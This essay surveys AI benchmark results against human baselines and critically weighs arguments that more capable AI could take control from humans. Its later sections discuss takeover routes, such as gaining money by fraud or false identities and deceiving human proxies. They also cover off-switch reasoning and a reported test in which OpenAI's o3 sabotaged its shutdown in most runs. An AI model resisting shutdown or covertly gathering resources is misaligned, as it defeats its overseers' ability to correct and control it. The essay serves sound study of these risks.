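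A tool's effect on one person's work can differ greatly from its effect on an organisation's. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

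### Unfamiliar puzzles

One unusually well-documented comparison between AI and people uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so general knowledge doesn't help much.

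The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that ten members of the public tried each game, and that it kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people solved each one. The 100% is not a typical person's score, although six or more people finished many of the games.

An AI's score on each level is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number a mid-ranked human took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. The foundation stops the run at that point. A cap limits the credit for beating the human. Only people who completed the level count towards h, so the baseline is somewhat better than a typical person, who might have given up.

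When the games came out, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects the model to the game) and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower score comes from a standard harness in which any company's model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher one comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

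Many news reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these were different tests and admits that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge increase. But the 99.9% may be the fairer figure to compare with people, because human players don't lose their train of thought after every move.

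With OpenAI's features on, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure it was clearly better than the people who completed the levels, though not on every level. It did much worse than humans on price, which is also measurable. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. Each human tester received $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game solved, so a game solved by a tester cost roughly $18.

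The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help, and they have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Research mathematics and expert exams

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a collection of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, launched it in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. Epoch later corrected the collection and cut it to 43 problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% for the model, or 42 of the 43.

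A typical person would score zero on these problems, so an AI can only sensibly be compared with specialists, individually or in groups. In 2025 Epoch held a competition at which eight teams of mathematicians and strong students spent four and a half hours on 23 problems, mostly from easier tiers. The average team solved about 19% of the problems, and about 35% were solved by at least one team. An AI that scored 25% would have beaten the average team but not the teams' combined result. The test also leaves out finding a problem worth solving, and it checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess can earn full marks.

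Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published it in January 2025, with questions from nearly a thousand specialists. One involves translating an ancient Palmyrene inscription, and another is about hummingbird anatomy. The organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which is partly why the first scores were all under 10%. By November 2025, Google was reporting 37.5% for its Gemini 3 Pro.

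Humanity's Last Exam measures AI against the best person in each field, since no one person is an expert on both Palmyrene and hummingbirds. Experts also make mistakes. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official answers. An AI might therefore lose marks for giving a correct answer.

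### Longer and longer tasks

METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. It records or estimates how long skilled people need for each task, mostly in software and research engineering, and then runs the AI on the same tasks. It fits a curve for the chance of success, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the AI's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon is therefore the length of task that the AI completes half the time. It does not measure how long the AI itself works.

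An AI can have a long horizon and still be unreliable. Suppose h is 40 hours and b is 1. The AI completes 40-hour tasks half the time and 10-hour tasks 80% of the time, and it reaches 99% only on tasks of 24 minutes or less. A 50% success rate may be acceptable to an employer who can easily check the result and try again, but it would not be acceptable in surgery.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR has since updated its tests. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is still doubling roughly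 every 3.6 months. METR's own account (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

The human times also depend on which people METR asks to do the tasks. In 2025 METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a software project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. Someone who knows the code may need only an hour for a task that would take a capable outsider a day.

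Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the charts mislead for a different reason. A benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy tasks over messy real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice. He writes that the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

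This is a serious objection to using METR's horizon to predict what AI can do in an office, but the company data may not measure ability any better. Employees choose what to hand over to AI, and if they give a better model harder or vaguer jobs, its success rate may barely rise. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures of the same detail and quality. Still, METR agrees with him that easily checked tasks can exaggerate real progress.

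### Office work and open-ended tasks

Tests of computer use are closer to ordinary jobs. In OSWorld 2.0, an AI operates desktop software to complete everyday tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6%, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking roughly 75 minutes. People scored about 72% on the original OSWorld in 2024, but that was a different test, so these scores do not show that Astra matches people.

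An AI can also get a question right once without getting it right every time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. The model answered questions from real spreadsheets and reports, and OpenAI says it got 62.5% of them right on all five attempts. An AI with a 91% chance of success on each attempt would succeed five times in a row about as often.

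Epoch tested six AI models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which were then at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capability. One institute's tasks are a narrow sample of work, but the result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the models with the highest test scores have already overtaken people at their jobs.

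Open-ended work that requires judgement and has no checkable answer is even harder to mark. According to Faisal, METR found in its November 2026 update that models still do this work less well than people and that none met the standard. OpenAI acknowledges the same gap in its own data. The same models can complete a week's worth of checkable work, so a long time horizon is poor evidence of good judgement.

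None of these tests involves physical skill. An AI could get full marks on all of them without being able to change a nappy or rewire a house. The tests also tend to cover work that is easy to mark, so AI could become superior in every way that people currently measure while humans are still better at many jobs.

### Uneven capability

AI systems are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but the model scored poorly on the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of that weakness to the official harness, which neither kept the model's reasoning between moves nor compressed long histories. Some of a model's apparent weaknesses may therefore come from how people run it.

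The ARC Prize Foundation thinks, more generally, that today's models reason well in subjects that their training data covers well and where training can give them exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. This would explain why they are so strong at mathematics and programming and weaker at work that depends on judgement.

AI models are uneven compared with one another, too. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering by 164 to 167. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon later took first place on a rival index but led on only four of the index's nine tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

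### Kelly's missing ladder

The writer Kevin Kelly thinks this unevenness is permanent. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He argues that no one can rank a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla by intelligence because each animal thinks differently. Squirrels remember where they hid thousands of acorns, which no human could do, and calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic. He therefore expects AI to produce many kinds of unfamiliar minds, each better than ours in some respects and worse in others.

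Kelly also argues from engineering that designers cannot optimize every trait of a machine at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He points out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

One mind can be better than another even though, as Kelly rightly says, one number cannot describe a mind. A system that scores 10, 10 and 9 on three dimensions is ahead of a person who scores 8 on each, and we can see this without combining the scores. Being ahead on every dimension is less likely when there are many of them, but it is still possible.

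Trade-offs between abilities don't rule it out either, because they only apply to designs with the same resources. A large data centre can run a chess program, a translator and a weather model together, and each can be better than any human at its task. Kelly could reply that this is a collection of machines, not one mind. But people who lost their work, or their say in how the world is run, to a collection of machines would have little reason to care about the difference.

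Some of his expectations about AI itself have held up better than others. In 2017 he could find no sign of AI performance doubling at regular intervals, but METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete and not its intelligence, has now done so for years. He also expected AI to consist largely of narrow minds for specific jobs, but the strongest systems of 2026 each use one set of weights to write software, prove theorems and fill in tax forms. His claim that no one machine will do everything people do seems to have held up better.

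AI has also been improving in areas where it was weak. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even once AI could solve the games. Astra passed the human baseline within six months of the launch. Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier set, the model's reasoning used the set's own number code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3's secret games to be unlike the public ones, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

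The main reply to Kelly is that an AI can be dangerous without being better than humans at everything. If a conflict depends on the first two tests, the system with 10, 10 and 6 wins. Weaknesses can still matter a lot if an opponent finds them. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat one of the world's strongest Go programs in 14 games out of 15 with a strategy that another computer program had discovered. The Go program was far better than any human on average, but it lost to an odd trick that a beginner might have spotted. People who rely on such weaknesses for their safety would have to find them before the machines' developers fixed them.

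### Vallor and what tests cannot measure

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema, she argued that calling machines superhuman shrinks our idea of what it means to be human. A machine earns the label by doing tasks faster or better than we do, so accepting the label means seeing a human as mainly something that does tasks, and forgetting that people also feel, care for one another and decide what is worth doing.

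This objection applies easily to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which measures people by the work that others will pay for. It is weaker against the fear of a successor. Someone can agree with Vallor that a machine that only does tasks is not more than human and still fear what it might do, just as people fear tigers without thinking them superhuman.

Some of what people value in one another does not depend on performance. A newborn baby would score lower than a chatbot on every test described here, but nobody concludes that the baby matters less. Citizens get one vote each, regardless of their exam results. A father who loves his daughter does not want to exchange her for a neighbour's child with better marks. If people's standing, relationships and moral worth don't depend on their scores, then losing to AI on every measure would not change them.

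Things that depend on being useful would be less safe. A translator may take pride in being needed and also live on her fees, and she could lose both to an AI that translates better for less money. Chess players have done better, since people still follow human champions decades after computers became stronger, but few professions can support themselves by drawing spectators. Equal standing also depends on institutions to enforce it, and they might not last if the people they protect had no bargaining power.

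The view that human worth is safe from comparison conflicts with a common defense of how humans treat pigs, which is that humans are more intelligent. If greater intelligence justifies that treatment, a sufficiently intelligent AI could use the same argument to justify treating humans that way. One alternative is to say that a being matters because it can suffer or enjoy its life. Pigs then matter too, and whether an AI matters depends on whether it feels anything, which neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath can detect.

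## The argument from greater intelligence to dominance

The second species argument is that AI more capable than humans could take control of the future from us, as humans took it from other animals. It has to show why greater ability would lead to control, since an AI system could outscore people on every test and still do what they tell it. Published versions range from two lines to six premises, and the short ones leave out the steps that are hardest to defend.

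### Three versions

The version that relies most on the comparison with animals is a 2024 wiki page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they have better cognitive abilities.
2. Therefore, if another "species" surpasses humans in cognitive abilities, humans will no longer control what happens afterwards, and the future will be worth only a small part of what it could have been.
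3. AI will overtake humans as the "species" with the best cognitive abilities.

The conclusion is that humans will lose control. The argument depends most on the second premise, because it generalizes from a single case, the rise of humans. It also adds a value judgement that the first premise does not support. None of the three premises is about the AI's goals. Even a superintelligence that only answered questions would satisfy the third premise, and the second would then imply that it takes over.

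Ngo's 2020 version, in *AGI safety from first principles*, fills that gap, since two of his four claims are about the AIs' goals. Ngo argues that human intelligence gives people control indirectly, by letting them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AI becomes a threat when it is better than people at the tasks they use to keep that control, so an AI that excelled only at proving theorems would not be a threat.

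The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument in an essay that AI Impacts dates to 2024. The only premise is that AGIs would be like "a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans", and the conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith calls the argument very far from airtight, but uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. He sometimes adds that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. Keep the Future Human, an essay arguing against building full AGI soon, uses nearly the same premise, describing AGI as adding "a new species of intelligence to Earth".

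Carlsmith's two lines are hard to disagree with, partly because their conclusion is so modest. Most people would be nervous about a more powerful species even if they expected it to be friendly. But the premise already includes the words "more powerful", so anyone who accepts it has accepted, without an argument, that greater intelligence leads to greater power. The two lines also leave out why anyone would build such systems, what the systems would aim at, and whether people could stop them.

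### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith had already supplied those steps three years earlier. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered whether all of the following would happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would let them do.
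2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, for instance more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
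6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The first two premises explain why the second "species" would exist. The third and fourth are about its aims. The fifth explains why it would have to become more powerful than humans, which would otherwise be an assumption. The sixth gives a reason to fear it.

The first premise requires less than superintelligence, since a system only has to beat the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power. But the system must also be able to plan and understand power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves, but it models only the Go board, so it could not plan to stop anyone from switching it off. Carlsmith thought in 2021 that existing systems lacked one or both of these abilities. His view is out of date on planning, since today's agents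 can finish software projects that take a person a week.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why the second premise might fail. Translating a text or classifying proteins doesn't seem to require planning or an understanding of power, and perhaps most valuable work is like that. Specialised systems may also be cheaper, just as factories benefit from specialised workers. But he also argues that planning is very useful for many of the jobs people want done, and that training might produce planners even where developers didn't need them.

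Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities multiply. Carlsmith gave the first a 65% chance and all six together about 5%, which implies a combined chance of about 8% for the other five if the first is true. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He calls these estimates subjective and highly unstable, so they are most useful for showing where someone disagrees with him. A reader who thinks the fifth premise is nearly certain once the fourth is true will be far more worried than he was, while one who thinks companies will avoid building planners will hardly be worried.

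The six premises do not mention animals. Carlsmith treats the comparison with chimpanzees as background and gives several reasons not to rely much on it. One is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to build and train AI.

### Elephants, moths and calculators

Animal species do not generally dominate less intelligent ones, which casts doubt on the claim that humans rule other animals because they are cleverer. AI Impacts points out that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any clear sense. Carlsmith makes the same point about chimpanzees and mice.

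Defenders of the argument can reply that intelligence matters only above some threshold. An elephant is much cleverer than a moth but cannot invent insecticide, while a species that can invent things can find a way to control almost any other animal. This is plausible, but it means that the evidence for the rule comes from only one species. Nobody knows whether there is a second threshold above human level, where a more intelligent being could control us as we can control moths. Even human control has limits, since attempts to get rid of rats often fail.

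AI Impacts also objects that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term. A calculator does sums better than any human, but this gives it no power over people. Carlsmith's first premise largely avoids this problem by specifying abilities that bring power, although he admits that which abilities do so can change with society and technology (skill at hacking, for example, brought no power in 1800).

If intelligence brings power, clever people should have much more power than everyone else. Katja Grace, the wiki page's main author, doubts that they do. In AI Impacts' 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She adds that elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than average, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force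 in the world.

One might answer that humans are all so similar in ability that these differences tell us little about a machine far beyond any of them. Grace replies that the human range can be wide. In chess she puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 Elo points, Elo being the standard rating system for chess. The system predicts that a player who is behind by d points will score

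1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game on average. With a gap of 2,000 points, that comes to about one point in every 100,000 games. So people can differ hugely at a contest of pure thought and still end up with fairly similar lives.

However, the relationship between I.Q. and income is a weak guide to open conflict. A clever person who wants her neighbour's house has to buy it, because the law protects less intelligent owners too. Grace's evidence shows that intelligence brings only modest advantages among people who live under shared laws and need one another's cooperation. It is much less informative about what would happen if an AI system could ignore those laws.

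### Power from culture

A more damaging objection is that no individual human is powerful enough to dominate anything. Humans share their discoveries and pass them on, so each generation starts with more than the last. Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob also benefits from banks, the internet and millions of strangers who work together. Very little of his power comes from his own intelligence rather than the accumulated intelligence of other people.

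Research on cultural evolution, the study of how knowledge and customs change as people pass them on, supports this. The standard reference is *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. He describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who were stranded at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from the spore cases of a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills ate nardoo too, but they grew weaker and died, probably because the way they prepared it did not remove an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. A third member of the expedition, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked a recipe that nobody could easily have worked out alone while starving.

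Experiments also support this. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes, but got roughly twice as many social problems right, such as copying a solution someone had shown them. Critics objected that the demonstrators were human, which may have given the children an advantage. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues taught players of a computer game to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net. Larger groups were more likely to preserve the skill of making the net.

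Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold a related view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They attribute human power to the use of tools, not to raw intelligence, and they think discussions of superintelligence confuse what a system can do with how much power it has.

If this is right, a machine as intelligent as one human would gain very little from its intelligence alone. Grace compares it to a Stone Age genius, who might contribute a piece of rope. A machine twice as intelligent as anyone alive would not have technology twice as good either, since technology comes from the whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI would have to match the whole project, not just von Neumann, to build such a weapon by itself.

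Culture still depends on minds that can absorb it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee called Gua alongside their infant son. Over nine months Gua learned to eat with a spoon and respond to many spoken requests, but she never learned to talk. Carlsmith counts learning, communicating and cooperating as parts of intelligence, and says they work together with inherited culture and technology. The cultural evidence therefore fits his account fairly well, although it refutes the idea that humans rule by individual brainpower.

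### A culture of machines

AI systems may be unusually good at what made humans powerful. A language model learns from an enormous stock of human writing before it does any work, so it doesn't start where Alice did. Developers can also cheaply copy a trained model, along with everything it has learned. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than humans at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating with one another. If so, AI would be a stronger rival under the cultural account than under the account based on individual intelligence.

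Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* had already predicted that copying and cultural learning among many AGIs would matter on the way to superintelligence. In 2022 he told Daniel Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that people underrate cultural evolution, and that intelligence can be spread across a group rather than confined to one mind. He asked listeners to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists thinking 1,000 times faster than normal. Each would do a year's thinking in about nine hours, and together they would do ten million scientist-years of thinking in one calendar year. He found it wild to think that humanity might make something like five centuries of progress within years or decades.

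Thinking faster does not speed up an experiment that depends on bacteria growing, though. If the experiment takes six weeks, a scientist sped up 1,000 times would experience the wait as 115 years. Ngo concedes that his imaginary scientists could not engage with the outside world nearly as easily. They might make rapid progress in mathematics and software but much less in medicine.

There are other reasons to doubt that AI would inherit all of human culture. Grace notes that people learn many things by copying those around them, and that some knowledge is built into objects. A factory's owner benefits from its designers' ideas even if nobody wrote them down. AI systems could learn such things if people gave them the same opportunities, but reading the internet would not be enough. Copies of one model may also be worse than a group of different people at correcting each other, because they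 tend to share the same mistakes. Ngo expects copies to share goals too, so they will be as safe as the first system, and having many of them won't help if it is unsafe.

Humans would also keep access to the growing stock of knowledge. If an AI designs a better battery, the AI's owner will probably sell it, and then everyone can use it. Grace adds that AI agents should be compared with people who have the best AI tools. An agent may be faster at jobs that need constant quick decisions, but the time a person takes to consult a program hardly matters for one large decision. How far this protects people depends on how much of the work they can still check themselves.

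The cultural account makes it look less likely that a lone machine somewhat cleverer than any human would conquer the world within days. It makes a large population of AI systems that share discoveries and do most of the world's research look more dangerous, because that population would have the kind of advantage over us that we have over other animals.

### What power needs besides intelligence

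Even a population like that would need more than knowledge. Grace says that money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy also help people gain power, and she knows of no reason why intelligence must eventually outweigh all of them.

Equally capable AI systems could end up with very different shares of the world's wealth, depending on the rules about who keeps their earnings. Suppose AI systems hold 1% of the world's wealth and people hold the other 99%. If the systems' wealth grows by 20% a year and people's by 3%, the systems will own more than half after about 30 years. But if the systems' owners take 17 of every 20 dollars the systems earn, the systems' own wealth will grow by only 3% a year, and their share will never rise above 1%.

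AI systems today generally earn nothing for themselves, because the proceeds go to the companies that run them. A capable system might still get money through theft, fraud, or paid work under a false name. It might also slip something that serves its own goals into work it does for someone else, as Grace suggests with a system that writes advertisements.

The law generally treats an AI system as property, so it cannot own a building or sign a lease in its own name. A person or company could sign on its behalf, but the system would then depend on someone who could change their mind, or on keeping that person deceived. Legislators could also grant AI systems legal rights, which would allow the systems to acquire property openly.

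Physical means are harder to get by thinking alone. A system with no robots can pay or persuade people to do things for it, and it can break into machines connected to the internet. But as Gil argues, it needs people until robots can do the rest of its physical work. A government that noticed the danger early could use its police and army in the meantime, as long as they did not depend on the same system.

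Ruling also depends on other people's consent. The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that rulers are always outnumbered by the people they rule, so even a tyrant depends on the opinion of his soldiers. An AI would start in a worse position than most tyrants, because many people would refuse to obey a machine. It could win some of them over by being persuasive or useful, and officials might keep following its advice because the advice had been good so far. A ruler with an army of robots would need much less consent.

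Grace tests the argument for AI risk by rewriting it with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and have interests that differ from those of the public, but most people do not expect them to end human control of the world. Carlsmith answers in a footnote that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them in key ways. A company's staff can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike. A company made up entirely of AI systems would not have these limits, so the record of ordinary corporations is only modestly reassuring about such a company.

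A system that could take control might not try to. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that powerful agents often end up cooperating or avoiding one another, and that AGI would be quite unlikely to subjugate or wipe out humans even if its goals differed from theirs. Whether that is right depends on the system's goals and on what it would lose by fighting.

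### Loss of control

If AI Impacts' three premises are true, humans will lose control over the future. Ngo's four claims support the weaker conclusion that there is a significant chance of this unless people work to prevent it. Carlsmith's first five premises lead to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, which he treats as possible in his estimates but does not predict. None of these premises implies that humans would die out. Butler's well-fed domestic humans would have lost control in the sense used in all these arguments, even if their numbers were still growing.

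Whether losing control would be a catastrophe is also a separate question. AI Impacts includes the answer in its second premise without defending it, while Carlsmith makes it a premise of its own. He is concerned with power that AI systems take from people who have lost control of them, so his argument allows that people might one day rightly choose to share power with machines.

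## Whether AI systems would have interests of their own and act together

AI systems could be a rival species only if they pursued goals of their own and had some common cause. Here, a system has a goal of its own if it pursues something its owners did not choose and would not approve of, whether or not it feels any desire.

### The drive to dominate

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard University, thinks people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and adds that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that intelligence and ambition go together in humans because natural selection shaped both, and ancestors who fought successfully for status and mates left more descendants. AI has no such evolutionary history because engineers design it.

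Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, argued the same with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that intelligence does not generate a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are very intelligent but live mostly alone and have little use for a social hierarchy. (Male orangutans do fight over females, which suits his argument well enough, since mating is exactly the sort of thing that evolution cares about and a chatbot does not do.)

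The objection is valid against the idea of AI as the robots in films, which resent their makers and want to rule them. Selection could in principle produce similar motives in AI systems that spread without permission, but intelligence alone is no reason to fear this.

However, many people who fear AI accept Pinker's premise that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Pinker is reassured that a clever machine need not want power, but Bostrom worries that it need not want anything good either. They disagree about whether a machine with an ordinary goal would seek power as a means to achieve it.

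### The coffee robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would have interests of their own, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and information, and almost none can be achieved by a system that has been switched off. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell likes to say that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off. He used the coffee robot to make this argument to LeCun in an online debate in 2019.

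Suppose the robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a chance q that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 1 − q if it leaves its off switch alone, and 1 − c if it disables the switch and loses c points for the time and trouble. It therefore does better to disable the switch whenever c is less than q, even without hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. With a 5% chance of being switched off, disabling the switch raises its expected score if the loss is below 0.05 points.

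LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. A safeguard would work for this robot, because a fine of 2 points for touching the switch would make c far larger than q, and the robot would leave the switch alone. But the fine applies only to actions the designer thought of, and a more capable robot might lock the kitchen door or persuade the owner to go out. The designer has to penalize every route to the same result, including routes the designer is not clever enough to imagine.

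Russell himself has proposed a different remedy, which shows that "almost any goal" has exceptions. Suppose the robot wants whatever its owner wants, but thinks the coffee is equally likely to be worth 1 point or −1 point to her. If it delivers the coffee regardless, it expects 0 points. If she knows which value is right and can switch the robot off, it gets 1 point half the time and 0 the other half, so it expects 0.5 and has a reason to keep its off switch working. It loses that reason if it becomes certain that it knows best. Nobody yet knows how to give a large AI model this goal reliably.

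Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, shutdown leads to one outcome, and staying on lets a machine choose among three others. If the four outcomes are assigned values at random, there is a three in four chance that the best one requires staying on. With 99 other outcomes, the chance is 99 in 100. The theorem covers perfect planners with randomly chosen goals, but developers train AI models on particular tasks, and a model may learn habits instead of a single goal that it tries to maximize.

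Some real models have resisted being shut down in tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that a program would shut it down before it had finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stopped resisting once the instructions said plainly that shutdown took priority over the problems. The models behaved more as if they were trying to finish the task than as if they feared death. Clearer instructions reduced the resistance greatly, which is reassuring about today's models as long as they follow such instructions.

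### Akin to us, or only human in manner

Pinker's argument assumes that AI has no evolutionary history, but a language model learns from the writings of people who do. Some representation of what the writer wants helps a model predict the next word of a love letter or a resignation speech, so a model that predicts such texts well must have learned a good deal of human psychology. Someone could conclude, as Moravec did about robots, that AI systems will be our offspring in mind if not in body, and that they will share enough of our values to treat us decently.

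But a model learns to imitate all kinds of people. The same model can write a mother's letter to her son and a kidnapper's letter to the mother, so its skill at either is little evidence of which motives, if any, will guide it when it acts. It has also never had some of the experiences that drive people, such as being hungry or having a child to protect. Later training, which rewards it for solving problems, could also give it goals with no close human equivalent, such as getting past an automated grader.

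Real kinship with humans would not make AI safe either. The most dangerous animal most people will ever meet is another human, and an AI could be thoroughly human and still resemble Stalin.

Language models seem to pick up some of our less attractive habits. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have had only the first round of training on text, favoured the group they were writing as and disparaged outsiders. So did some models that had further training.

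This is evidence of what models learn from human writing, but it is weak evidence that AI systems would be loyal to one another. A base model that continues the words "We are" writes as one of the people whose writing it learned from, so its "we" will usually refer to a nation, a political party or a football club. Training on human writing gives a model the pattern of favouring one's own side, but doesn't determine which side the model would take as its own.

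### Many owners or many copies

The leading AI systems belong to competing companies and work for millions of users who want different things. AI agents negotiating for the buyer and the seller of a used car have opposite aims, and a bank's fraud detector works against the programs that fraudsters use. If this continues, AI systems will be no more united than lawyers. People could also use one company's model to check another's work.

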